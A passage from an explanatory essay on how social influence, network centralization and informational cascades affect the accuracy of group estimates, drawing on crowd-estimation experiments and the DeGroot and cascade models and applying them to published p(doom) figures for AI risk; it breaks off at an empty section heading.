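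The most worrying result is that crowds that saw the consensus did not recover when the first answers to a question were poor, while crowds that saw recent or confident answers did. Simoiu and colleagues attribute the difference to people anchoring on the consensus. Whether a question started well was a matter of luck, because the first three people to answer it never saw anyone else's answer.

### Reading a narrow range of AI risk estimates

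Outside readers of AI risk estimates could be misled in the same way, because the danger depends on how the estimates came to agree, not on their subject. If ten specialists see one another's figures and then all put p(doom) between 8% and 12%, a minister could easily conclude that the true value is almost certainly in that range. Before the specialists saw those figures, their estimates might have ranged from 1% to 40%. The wider range would be a more accurate guide to what they know, even if each specialist's final estimate is better than their first.

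The lesson about averages also applies to AI risk estimates. The five published figures discussed earlier have a median of 10 but a mean of 28.9. If all five people saw the mean and moved halfway towards it, the median would rise to about 19 without any new evidence about AI. That shift could make the median more or less accurate, depending on the true value, as in Mavrodiev and colleagues' model.

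The size of these effects can't be carried over to public AI risk estimates. The Zurich participants were students with no stake in the answers, who revised the same estimate four times within minutes. People with a public p(doom) may have defended it for years, which should make them harder to move. But they may also want to fit in with colleagues, a motive that the Zurich payments were designed to remove. Lorenz and colleagues found weaker effects on easier questions and among more confident people. This suggests that someone who has never thought about AI risk should be more open to influence than Yudkowsky or LeCun, but the experiment didn't test this on any question about the future.

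In these experiments, the researchers could also check each crowd's answers against the correct ones. Simoiu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people guessed a number of sweets. Those who saw the previous guess or the average guess tended to go too high, while those who saw the best guess so far stayed accurate. Researchers can't show survey respondents the best p(doom) so far, because nobody knows which estimate is closest to the truth.

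Published p(doom) figures still vary enormously, but that doesn't show that the estimates are independent. Rauhut and colleagues warn that people easily overlook social influence because opinions tend to stay diverse afterwards. The spread might have been even wider if nobody had seen anyone else's estimate, and there is no control group to compare it with.

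## When social influence makes a crowd more accurate

In the Zurich experiment, the students' estimates converged, but the crowd barely became more accurate. In other experiments, the average answer became clearly more accurate after people saw one another's answers. The result depends largely on whose estimates influence everyone else's, which can be calculated with a simple model of opinion change.

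### The DeGroot model

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the model in 1974. In it, everyone starts with their own estimate. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of it and the current estimates of those they follow. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change. The weight a person gives their own estimate is called their self-weight.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara put p(doom) at 10%, 20% and 60%. Each has a self-weight of 50% and gives a weight of 25% to each of the other two estimates. Anna's second estimate is half of 10 plus a quarter of 20 plus a quarter of 60, or 25%. Ben moves to 27.5% and Clara to 37.5%, and all three then average again using the new numbers. The table also shows what happens if Clara is more stubborn, with a self-weight of 80% and a weight of 10% for each of the others.

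| Round | Estimates if Clara's self-weight is 50% | Mean | Estimates if it is 80% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 10, 20, 60 | 30 |
| Second | 25, 27.5, 37.5 | 30 | 25, 27.5, 51 | 34.5 |
| Third | 28.8, 29.4, 31.9 | 30 | 32.1, 32.8, 46.1 | 37 |
| Eventually | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 40, 40, 40 | 40 |

DeGroot showed that, under broad conditions, such a group ends up agreeing on a weighted average of its first estimates. If all three have the same self-weight, each first estimate counts for a third and the group settles on its original mean. If Clara is stubborn, her first estimate counts for five ninths and the others count for two ninths each:

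(2/9 × 10) + (2/9 × 20) + (5/9 × 60) = 40

Anna and Ben still give Clara's estimate a weight of 25%. She gains influence only because she moves less, so the estimate they average in stays high while their own estimates rise. When each person divides their remaining weight equally among the others, a person's final weight is proportional to 1/(1 − self-weight), which is 2 for Anna and Ben and 5 for Clara. Her stubbornness reduces the error of the group's mean from 20 points to 10 if the true value is 50%, but increases it from 10 points to 20 if the true value is 20%.

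Real groups seldom reach complete agreement. *Consensus and Disagreement* (Banerjee and Compte, 2022) offers one reason, using a model in which people choose how to combine opinions and adopt DeGroot's rule only if communication is free of noise. With even a little noise, they do better by keeping substantial weight on their own first opinion. Conviction has a similar effect in Mavrodiev and colleagues' model of the Zurich experiment. This behavior fits public AI risk estimates better than DeGroot's rule does, since people keep disagreeing for years, but DeGroot's weights still help predict which way a group's mean will move.

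### How much weight one person can have

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that a large group of this kind stays accurate only if the weight of its most influential person shrinks towards zero as the group grows, as Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) summarize the condition in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*.

The reason is easiest to see if the first estimates are independent and unbiased, and all have the same variance s². If the final weights are w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, then

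variance of the final average = s²(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

When each person's estimate has variance s², equal weights of 1/n give the group's average a variance of s²/n, which shrinks as people join. If one person always keeps a weight of one half, the variance can't fall below s²/4 however many people join, so the group's typical error stays at least half as large as a single person's.

A star network, in which one person at the center sees everyone and everyone else sees only the center, breaks the condition. If everyone gives their own estimate 50% weight, the center's first estimate eventually counts for half of the result, however large the network is. A star of 40 people is then worth about 3.9 independent estimates, and no star of this kind is worth more than four. If each of the 40 instead exchanges estimates with four others, every first estimate counts for 1/40 and the group is worth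 the full 40.

### An experiment with networks of 40

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola compared decentralized and star networks in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online and randomly assigned them to 34 groups of 40, made up of 13 decentralized networks, 13 stars and eight control groups. Each person in a decentralized network had four neighbors.

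Participants estimated quantities from pictures. Some groups answered four questions about counts or amounts, such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal. Others answered five questions about percentages, such as the share of people in a crowd who were wearing hats. Everyone answered each question three times, with a minute for each answer. Before the second and third answers, people in the networks saw the average of their neighbors' latest answers. In a star-shaped network, 39 of the 40 members had only one neighbor, so the "average" they saw was a single stranger's guess. The researchers didn't tell participants what shape their network had. People in the control groups answered again without seeing anyone else's answers.

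The researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the first answers to that question, so they could combine questions about calories with questions about hats.

| Measure | Control groups, first to third answer | Decentralized networks, first to third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the estimates | 0.97 to 0.95 | 0.96 to 0.55 |
| Average individual error | 1.00 to 0.97 | 0.99 to 0.76 |
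| Error of the group's mean | 0.69 to 0.68 | 0.69 to 0.62 |

The estimates in the decentralized networks narrowed sharply, as they had in Zurich, but this time the mean improved by about 10%. The error of the median fell by 12%, from 0.76 to 0.67. The mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 networks, though in some only slightly. The chance to revise can't explain the gain, because the control groups had as many chances and their mean hardly changed. The improved mean was still more than half a standard deviation from the truth.

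Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich experiment, with its groups of 12, was too small to detect an improvement of this size. Simulations based on the Zurich data support that explanation, but they don't show that the Zurich crowd actually improved.

The spread of estimates fell by 42% in the star networks and 43% in the decentralized networks, but the star networks' means did not reliably improve. Whether they improved depended on the first estimate of the person at the center. If it was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32, but if it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The further that first estimate was from the mean, the further the mean moved toward it (correlation 0.92).

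A center could therefore improve the group's mean even when the center's own estimate was less accurate than that mean. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a center who says 120 is further off but still pulls the mean in the right direction. Some star networks improved more than the typical decentralized network through this kind of luck, and an observer who didn't know the answers couldn't have identified which ones.

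### Why the average moved towards the truth

The improvement in the median and the small gain in Zurich have partly the same explanation. On 21 of the 24 questions about counts and amounts, the group's mean was on the same side of the median as the truth, so people who moved towards the mean were likely to bring the median closer to the truth.

Equal averaging would have left the mean unchanged, so something else must explain why it improved. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that people with larger errors revised their estimates more, with a correlation of 0.41. This is partly because someone with a wild guess is usually far from their neighbors' average and so has further to move. But among people equally far from their neighbors' average, the less accurate ones still revised more, with a correlation of 0.25.

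In the DeGroot model, this means more accurate people had higher self-weights and so gained influence, as Clara did. The link between accuracy and stubbornness varied from group to group, and the groups where it was strongest improved the most. Across the 59 estimates by decentralized networks, the strength of the link had a correlation of −0.71 with the change in the mean's error. In the star networks, the link made no significant difference, because the center's estimate outweighed its effect.

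A person's error on one kind of question barely predicted their error on another, with average correlations of 0.04 for the counts and 0.03 for the percentages, so the accurate people were not better estimators in general. Most likely, people had some sense of how well they had judged each picture. For example, someone who had counted a few rows of candies had more reason to keep their estimate than someone who had guessed.

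People can also be stubborn for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) examined politically charged questions, on which partisans tend to hold more extreme beliefs and respond less to what others think. The average estimates of like-minded partisan groups improved, although they should have become less accurate if the most biased people moved least. Bownds (2019), in a short account of the paper, calls this finding counterintuitive. Mahjabin and Baten later examined data from one of the paper's experiments and found that self-weight and initial error were negatively correlated on all four questions, at between −0.12 and −0.19. More accurate people were therefore still slightly more stubborn, but differences in accuracy explained less than 4% of the variation in self-weight.

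The link can disappear when people are sure of a wrong answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes experiments in which anonymous participants saw only limited information about others' answers. How well a group eventually did depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. A question can be hard without being tricky, if people who don't know the answer realize it. Most of the learning came from participants who admitted to being undecided, but people who get a tricky question wrong tend to be confident and see no need to change their answers.

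### When a central voice helps

Golub and Jackson's condition makes centralization look like a defect. Almaatouq and colleagues argue that it depends on how the first estimates are distributed. They use a formula that mixes one central person's first estimate with the group's mean:

collective estimate = ω × central person's estimate + (1 − ω) × group's mean

Here, ω is the level of centralization. When ω is 0, everyone's estimate counts equally, and when it is 1, the group adopts the central person's estimate. The central person is chosen at random.

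Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their answers are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 1,140. The one very high guess raises the mean to 300. If ω is one third, the collective estimate is 200 plus a third of the central person's number. Putting any of the first four people at the center lowers the estimate to between 220 and 240, while putting the fifth there raises it to 580. A center chosen at random therefore improves the estimate four times out of five.

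If the answers are instead 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130, the mean is 100, which is exactly right. Four of the five possible centers would move the mean away from the truth, and the fifth would leave it unchanged. More generally, when estimates have no long tail and their mean is close to the truth, giving one person more weight mostly adds that person's error.

Almaatouq and colleagues proved that giving one random person lasting influence can make a crowd more accurate when its estimates are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare errors are large enough to dominate the mean. Because such errors are rare, the person chosen is unlikely to have made one. When estimates follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape, this influence tends to help if the crowd guesses too high or its guesses are very scattered, and tends to do harm if the guesses are close together and too low.

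They then tested the idea on data from four published experiments, including the ones in Zurich and on networks of 40 people. The data contained 15,562 individual estimates from 2,885 participants in 99 groups, on 54 tasks. For each task, the researchers calculated whether a log-normal distribution or a bell curve fitted the first estimates better. The more heavy-tailed the first estimates were, the more likely a group was to improve after interacting. Centralized groups were more accurate than decentralized ones when the log-normal distribution fitted better, and less accurate when the bell curve did.

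One weakness of the test is that Almaatouq and colleagues treat a group's average before any interaction as perfectly decentralized and assume that interaction can only increase centralization. Much of their evidence therefore compares groups before and after people saw others' answers, but those groups may have changed for reasons other than unequal influence.

Whether centralization improves an estimate also depends on how improvement is measured. Almaatouq and colleagues' theory concerns how often centralization brings the estimate closer to the truth, and they note that other measures can give different results. In the example with the guess of 1,140, a random center helps in four cases out of five, but the average error is 200 with or without one. The average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, rises by about half. Someone who would suffer badly from a single disastrous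 estimate therefore shouldn't want a random center in that example.

### Discussion as well as numbers

People who disagree about AI risk usually exchange arguments, which the experiments above left out. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked people for private estimates, then had small groups discuss the questions and agree on answers. Averaging the groups' answers was more accurate than averaging the estimates of a large independent crowd. Participants later reported that giving explicit reasons had been an important part of the discussion. But Becker points out that the researchers didn't compare these groups with groups that exchanged only numbers, so the benefit could have come from the numbers alone.

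Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, made that comparison using AI models instead of people. They had already repeated the result with human participants, on questions such as how many countries are in the Southern Hemisphere. In the new study, three small language models from different companies estimated how many disks were in a jar in each of 14 photographs, then exchanged short messages in groups of three until they agreed.

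The average of a group's three first estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the group's agreed answer by about 2.5. The typical error of the models' individual estimates also fell, from a factor of about 3.0 to 2.5. The models improved less when they saw one another's numbers without discussing them. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion, which is consistent with copies making similar errors and so adding little to one another's estimates. However, three small language models may not behave like a group of people with reputations to protect.

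Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, explain why discussion sometimes fails. A conversation in which everyone can hear everyone else looks decentralized, but talkative or persuasive people can gain far more influence than the rest. The group then works like a centralized network, even though nobody chose its center. This is less of a problem when people exchange only numerical estimates, because a person can gain extra influence only by refusing to revise their own.

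They propose a simple guide to whether discussion will improve accuracy, which is the share of people whose first estimates lie on the same side of the mean as the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy and the mean moves only a little, this share is the chance that a dominant speaker pulls the mean toward the truth. In the example with the guess of 1,140, four of the five first estimates are below the mean, as is the truth, so the chance is 80%. Discussion should tend to help when the share is above one half and do harm when it is below. Their results support the general pattern, in that the effect of discussion varied with the distribution of first estimates, while the effect of exchanging numbers was relatively stable.

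### Better individuals in a worse crowd

Pilgrim and Becker used the diversity prediction theorem to work out when people become more accurate although their group's average gets worse:

change in average squared individual error = change in squared collective error + change in diversity

When diversity falls, individuals gain accuracy relative to their group's average. In the trials where it fell, this relative gain equaled about 64% of the group's original diversity. The average member therefore became less accurate only if the squared error of the group's average rose by more than that.

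Suppose the true value is 20% and Anna, Ben and Clara settle on 40% because Clara is stubborn. The squared collective error rises from 100 to 400, but diversity falls from about 467 to zero, so the average squared individual error falls from about 567 to 400.

However, only Clara has become more accurate. Anna was 10 points off and Ben was exactly right, and both are now 20 points off. The average improved because Clara's error was so large that halving it outweighed the increase in everyone else's errors. People fared better than this in the experiments described earlier, but the identity alone doesn't guarantee that most members benefit.

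Pilgrim and Becker also derive how far the group's mean will move:

movement of the mean = standard deviation of the first estimates × c × r

Here, c measures how unequal the final weights are, and r is the correlation between people's weights and their first estimates. When Clara is stubborn, the standard deviation is 21.6 points, c is 0.47 and r is 0.98, which gives the 10-point move from 30% to 40%. The mean doesn't move if everyone has the same weight, because c is then zero, or if weight is unrelated to the estimates, because r is then zero.

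They split the effect on accuracy into two competing tendencies: calibration, in which influence goes to accurate people, and herding, in which it goes to people whose opinions are close to the average. This is a narrower meaning of "herding" than usual. If the two balance, the group's mean doesn't change. More calibration generally helps, but too much can move the mean past the truth, because even the group's most accurate member may be further from the truth than the original average.

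The same reasoning applies to experts. Suppose an expert's typical error is 10 points, and the group average's is 20 points and unrelated to the expert's. The expert does best by giving the group average 20% of the weight, which reduces the typical error to about 9 points. Under these assumptions, even a very inaccurate group should get some weight, and the right amount depends on how accurate the expert and the group are.

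### Whether AI risk estimates meet the conditions

Public discussion of AI risk has some highly central people. Hubinger's estimate reached a vast audience, and almost none of those readers can have changed Hubinger's mind. This makes Hubinger more powerful than the central participants in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's experiment, who saw the average of the other 39 people's answers. In the DeGroot model, if one person never changes their estimate and everyone else keeps revising theirs, giving that person's some weight, the whole group ends up with that person's estimate. Readers also give some weight to their own first impressions, so the real effect must be smaller, but it would still pull estimates in one direction.

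Repetition can also give one person's opinion too much weight. *The Strength of Weak Leaders* (Büchel, Klößner and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem and reports an experiment on teams arranged in a star around a leader. If members don't allow for hearing the same opinion again through other people, the leader's first opinion gets several times the weight of anyone else's, which is too much unless the leader is far better informed. Someone who reads Hubinger's 10% estimate, then hears 10% from two friends who read the same post, can easily count one estimate three times.

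Several famous commentators are much safer than one, as long as they are independent. If ten commentators each had 5% of the total weight and a huge public shared the rest, the combined estimate could be worth up to 40 independent estimates, compared with four if a single commentator had half the weight. People who work at the same few companies and read the same papers are unlikely to be that independent.

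The argument that a central voice can protect a crowd's average from absurd guesses is weaker for probabilities. One person can ruin the average guess for a jar of candies by saying a billion, but nobody can put p(doom) above 100%. In a group of 100 people, changing one answer can move the mean by at most one percentage point. Group estimates of percentages can still improve when people learn from others. In the experiment with networks of 40, the results for each network in the appendix show that the error of the mean fell by an average of about 0.10 standard deviations for percentage questions and less than 0.04 for the others.

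Estimates limited to between 0 and 100 can still be skewed. Four of the five published figures discussed earlier (0, 10, 10, 25 and 99.5) are below their mean of 28.9. By Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát's guide, a dominant speaker chosen at random from the five would have an 80% chance of pulling the mean in the right direction if the true value is below 28.9%, and a 20% chance if it is above. Using the guide therefore requires knowing roughly the answer that the five people disagree about. People also don't become famous at random. If a startling number makes someone more quotable, people with extreme estimates will become dominant speakers more often than they would in Almaatouq and colleagues' model.

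The decentralized networks improved because more accurate people revised their estimates less. This mechanism is the hardest to count on, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI risk. The participants could see the jar or crowd they were estimating and had some sense of how well they had judged it, but people estimating the chance of human extinction have no such check. Mahjabin and Baten also cite work in which networks changed over time to give high performers more influence. People can't shift their attention to the best forecasters of extinction in this way without scores that show who they are.

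Confidence is also high at both ends of the range. Suppose the people behind the five published figures revised their estimates as in the DeGroot model. The two at 0% and 99.5% give their own estimates a weight of 95%, the other three give theirs 50%, and each person splits the remaining weight equally among the other four. The group would eventually agree on about 45%, compared with an original mean of 28.9%. This shift would come entirely from the differences in self-weight, since nobody would have learned anything new about AI.

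The individuals might still become more accurate on average, but with estimates this far apart, that improvement means little. If the true value were 10% and all five people came to agree on 50%, their average squared error would fall slightly, from about 1,667 to 1,600, but four of the five would be further from the truth than before.

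## Informational cascades

The groups in those experiments lost accuracy when the wrong people had influence. A crowd can lose most of its evidence even when everyone weighs other people's opinions correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar result the same year.

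### The premises of the model

People choose one after another, in an order that everyone knows. They all have the same two options, such as planting a new kind of corn or keeping the old one, and at the start each option is equally likely to be the better one. Everyone wants to choose correctly, and no one cares about fitting in or faces a penalty for standing out.

Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that no one else sees. It points to the better option more often than not, and people's signals are independent of each other given which option is better. Each person also sees what everyone before them chose.

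Cascades can form because people see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. If people could see all the earlier signals, the evidence would accumulate and late choosers would almost always be right. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of patients who turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue turned them down. A patient who sees three refusals can't tell whether three people found something wrong with the kidney or two of them copied the first.

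### Why one cascade in four is wrong

Suppose the new corn is better and each signal is right 70% of the time. Anna chooses first and follows her signal. Ben can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If Anna and Ben both plant the new corn, Clara knows that Anna's signal favored it and that Ben's probably did too. Even if her own signal favors the old corn, she should still think there is a 57% chance that the new corn is better, so she plants it. Because she would have planted it whatever her signal was, the next person learns nothing from her choice. That person is in the same position as Clara was, and so is everyone after them, so an informational cascade has begun.

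There are three possible results after Anna and Ben have chosen:

both right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595

both wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195

one of each: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

If they chose differently, their signals must have been opposed, so Clara learns nothing from them and the process starts again with her. Eventually a pair will agree and start a cascade. The chance that this cascade is wrong is 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

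Anna, who has only her own signal, is wrong 30% of the time. Someone far down the line, who can see thousands of earlier choices, is still wrong about 25% of the time. If people pooled their signals instead, the majority of 25 signals would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and the majority of 101 would be wrong less than once in 50,000 times.

The 25% figure depends partly on the assumption that people flip a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced. If they followed their own signals instead, Ben's choice would always reveal his signal. A wrong cascade would then need two wrong signals in a row, and its chance would fall to 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%.

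A slight improvement in Anna's evidence makes the result worse. If her signal is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it, Ben copies her when they disagree instead of tossing a coin. Everyone else copies her too, so the whole line is wrong 29% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept junior judges from simply following senior ones. In public discussion of AI risk, senior people tend to speak first, since a journalist is more likely to ask Hinton than a graduate student for an estimate.

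### Why cascades break easily

A cascade of a million people contains no more evidence than the two choices that started it. An observer who understands this should be only 75% confident that the million are right. In the corn example, a public report favoring the old corn could break the cascade even if such reports were right only 57% of the time. The next person whose own signal also favored the old corn would plant it, and choices would start to reveal evidence again.

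Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how much public evidence helps when each signal is right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if an average of one public signal, as accurate as a private one, appears over the 1,000 choices, and to 98% if an average of ten appear.

But public evidence can do harm if it appears before anyone has chosen. If a report is slightly more accurate than Anna's signal, she follows it, and so does everyone after her. Their private signals never affect their choices, which all depend on one weak report. A preliminary finding about AI risk could have this effect if it reached everyone at once, before they had formed their own opinions.

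People may also abandon a cascade because they suspect that circumstances have changed. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives an example with a 5% chance that the better option has switched after 100 people have chosen. The common choice then reverses more than 9% of the time, because the suspicion leads the next person to consult their own signal.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real case in a New Mexico village. None of its 84 corn growers planted a new hybrid in 1945, but 60% planted it in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. In 1949, only 3% did, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. The speed of the reversal fits the model, but the growers could also taste the corn themselves, so each might have switched back without watching anyone else.

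### Cascades in the laboratory and on a news site

In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published a laboratory test that closely reproduced the model. They used two urns, each with three balls. Two balls in one urn were marked "a", and two in the other were marked "b". A die roll decided which urn was used. Six people took turns looking privately at a ball drawn from that urn and then announcing which urn they thought it was. Each ball went back before the next draw, and a correct guess earned $2.

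In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses outweighed somebody's own draw, and a cascade formed in 41 of those rounds, sometimes on the wrong urn. The experiment shows that people will go against their own evidence without any pressure to conform. Conditions were unusually clear because everyone knew that a draw pointed to the correct urn two thirds of the time, whereas nobody knows how often one AI researcher's evidence about extinction points to the right answer.

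*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020) used more ordinary questions, such as which of two shapes was larger or which of two paintings was by Van Gogh. According to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-choice questions. In one condition, people answered in turn and saw how many earlier participants had picked each answer. In the other, they answered without this information.

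The main analysis covered the 25 questions that people answering alone usually got right. Eight sessions produced 200 majority answers in each condition. The majority was right 179 times when people answered independently and 160 times when they could see earlier answers. Seven sessions had fewer correct majorities when people could see earlier answers, and in the eighth the two conditions tied.

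Individual answers nevertheless became more accurate. This can happen because influence makes group members agree more. Suppose 70% of people get a question right when they answer alone. A group of 100 such people will almost always have a correct majority. If influence makes every group unanimous, and 90% of the groups are right, individual accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the share of groups with a correct majority falls from nearly 100% to 90%.

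Frey and van de Rijt also ran the experiment online with groups of 100. When the question was easy, the group eventually recovered from early mistakes. When it was difficult, a wrong majority persisted to the end. Their model explains this difference by showing that, when social influence is strong, a question that 30% of people get wrong on their own has two stable results, one in which about 99% of the group answers correctly and one in which only about 7% does. If only 10% of people get it wrong on their own, only the mostly correct result is stable.

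Social influence made majority votes more accurate in online groups of 100 when most people answering alone were wrong. The majority was correct 30% of the time in groups that saw earlier answers, compared with 9% in independent groups. Smaller online groups showed no such benefit. Independent answers are therefore a better basis for a majority vote only if most people answering alone would be right.

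Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, compared a model in which people answer one after another with one in which everyone first answers alone and then revises. Most of the group could end up wrong in both models, but less often when people started with independent answers. Early mistakes have less effect if everyone else's first opinion is already on record.

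Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people follow an early choice or just agree with it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), solved this by randomly assigning the first vote on a news site where users vote comments up or down, so that it was unrelated to a comment's quality. Over five months, according to MIT News, they gave some of 101,281 comments an initial up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone as a control group.

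*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor 2013, *Science*) reports that a planted up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote a comment up and raised comments' final scores by 25%. A planted down-vote had no lasting effect, because the users who followed it were offset by others who voted the comment up to correct it.

The experiment shows that a single arbitrary vote can have a lasting effect on a real website. It doesn't show a cascade in the strict sense, because the voters could read each comment and gained nothing by judging it correctly. Some may have wanted to agree with others or paid more attention to a comment that someone had already liked. The results for down-votes also show that people sometimes resist an early opinion, so it is risky to assume that every prominent p(doom) moves later estimates towards it.

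### People often trust themselves too much

In the model, people give others' choices as much weight as they deserve, but participants in experiments usually give them less. In 2010, the economist Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 experiments based on the model. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own signals, they earned 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have by choosing at random.

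In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) found the same tendency in a different task. They showed 600 people grids of 225 orange and purple balls, always split 115 to 110, and asked which color was more common. Answering correctly took patience. The half of participants who earned $1.25 for each correct answer were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the half who earned five cents.

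Another 393 people then estimated how accurate these participants had been. Their initial estimates averaged 60% for the well-paid group and 57% for the badly paid one. When they combined two people's guesses, they treated the badly paid person's guess as if it were right about 56% of the time. Measured in log odds, which add up across independent pieces of evidence, this is only about half the weight the guess deserved.

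This discount would make wrong cascades much rarer. If everyone in the corn example gave each earlier choice slightly less than half the weight of their own signal, they would follow their own signals until one option was three choices ahead. The chance of a wrong cascade would then be 0.3³/(0.3³ + 0.7³), or about 7%. Stubborn people make some mistakes by relying on their own signals, but their choices give those after them more evidence.

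Dasaratha and He also describe a 2004 experiment by Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker in which people could buy signals. Many later participants bought them even when this was a bad deal, although in theory only the first person should have bought one and everyone else should have copied.

People's tendency to underweight others' judgments doesn't remove the danger, since Frey and van de Rijt's participants still followed one another enough to make wrong majorities more common. It is also unclear how far this tendency extends to AI risk, because participants in these experiments were weighing the judgments of strangers who had done the same simple task. A reader may discount a stranger's opinion of AI but give too much weight to Hinton's.

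People may also be bad at telling which opinions deserve more weight. Only 55% of Dasaratha and He's participants expected the well-paid group to be more accurate, although the difference in pay was explicit. Someone reading a list of p(doom) estimates usually has even less information, because the list seldom shows whether a figure took months of work or a few seconds in an interview.

### Why a stated probability reveals more than a choice

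Public p(doom) estimates meet some of the assumptions of the informational cascade model. People often publish them one after another, can see many earlier estimates, and rarely know all the evidence behind them. However, the estimates are probabilities rather than choices between two options, which in theory is enough to prevent a cascade.

Clara's choice in the corn example revealed nothing about her signal because she would have planted the new corn either way. If she had instead stated the probability that the new corn was better, she would have said 88% with a favorable signal and 57% with an unfavorable one, and the next person could have worked out her signal from her answer. If everyone stated their probabilities, later people would know every earlier signal and eventually become almost certain of the truth.

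In *On the convergence of informational cascades* (1993), Lee worked out the general conditions for wrong cascades. They can always arise when people choose from a finite list of options. If people can choose any value in a continuous range, their choices generally converge on the correct one, because a small difference in someone's evidence usually changes their choice slightly, so each choice reveals something about that evidence.

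Banerjee's model is an exception. People in it can choose any number between 0 and 1, but only one number is right and a near miss earns nothing. Some people have no signal, and the rest have one that is either exactly right or worthless, without knowing which. If an earlier person chose 0.37, choosing 0.38 as a compromise makes no sense, because 0.37 might be exactly right and 0.38 almost certainly isn't. People therefore copy the number exactly and may all settle on a wrong one.

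The payoff in Banerjee's model doesn't suit p(doom), because someone who says 11% when the best estimate is 10% is barely wrong. Lee's result is more relevant, but it requires people to infer the evidence behind each estimate. To do this with Clara's 57%, the next person has to know how reliable her signal was and which earlier opinions she had already taken into account. People rarely give this information with their p(doom) figures, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

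### How rounding, silence and signatures hide evidence

In practice, people round their probabilities. Four of the five published figures discussed earlier are multiples of five. Rounding reduces a continuous range to a short list of options, which makes cascades possible again.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a case in which people receive signals that are right 70% of the time but can answer only 0, 50% or 100%. Their loss is the square of the distance between their answer and the truth. Following the signal to one of the extremes gives an expected loss of 0.3, while answering 50% always gives a loss of 0.25. The first person therefore answers 50% whatever their signal is. Everyone after them does the same, so nobody learns anything from the sequence of answers.

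Adding the options 25% and 75% reduces the typical long-run error from 50 points to less than 20. But weaker evidence requires a much finer scale. When signals are right only 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three. If most individual evidence about AI extinction is weak, rounding could hide nearly all of it.

Suppose that the published figure is 10% and each reader has a small piece of independent evidence that should raise or lower the odds by a factor of 1.2. Each reader should then say about 12% or 8%. If readers report to the nearest percentage point, everyone can see which way their evidence pointed. If they round to the nearest ten, they all say 10%. If ten readers in a row had evidence that the danger is greater, their combined evidence would justify an estimate of about 41%, but the public record would show only ten more people who agreed with the original figure.

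An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret because it may reflect careful thought or may mean "I don't know". Later readers who can't tell which may give the number more weight than the respondent intended.

Evidence can also stay hidden when people keep their estimates private. Someone who concludes that p(doom) is 0.1% may see no reason to announce it, and someone who concludes that it is 60% may keep quiet because they work for an AI company. To everyone else, both look like people who have never considered the question. If people who broadly agree with the published figures are more willing to speak, the published estimates will suggest more agreement than there is, and people making later estimates will start from them.

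Yes-or-no acts, such as signing a statement, come closest to the original cascade model. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A signature did not show how high the signer's estimate was, since someone with a p(doom) of 2% or 60% could have signed.

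Suppose a researcher would sign a public statement on AI risk if their p(doom) were above 5%. After seeing who has already signed, they put the risk at about 12%. Their own evidence might then halve the odds, lowering their estimate to about 6%, or double them, raising it to about 21%. They sign in either case, so others can't tell from the signature which way their evidence pointed. The next researcher may still count it as another independent judgment. This example doesn't show that a cascade produced the 2023 statement, because many signatories had studied the subject for years and could have signed without looking at anyone else's name.

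A list of signatories would be much more informative if each person added a probability, preferably one they had written down before seeing the other names. Readers could then tell from an estimate of 6% or 21%, for example, whether a researcher's own evidence suggested a lower or higher risk.

### Cascades, conformity and reputation

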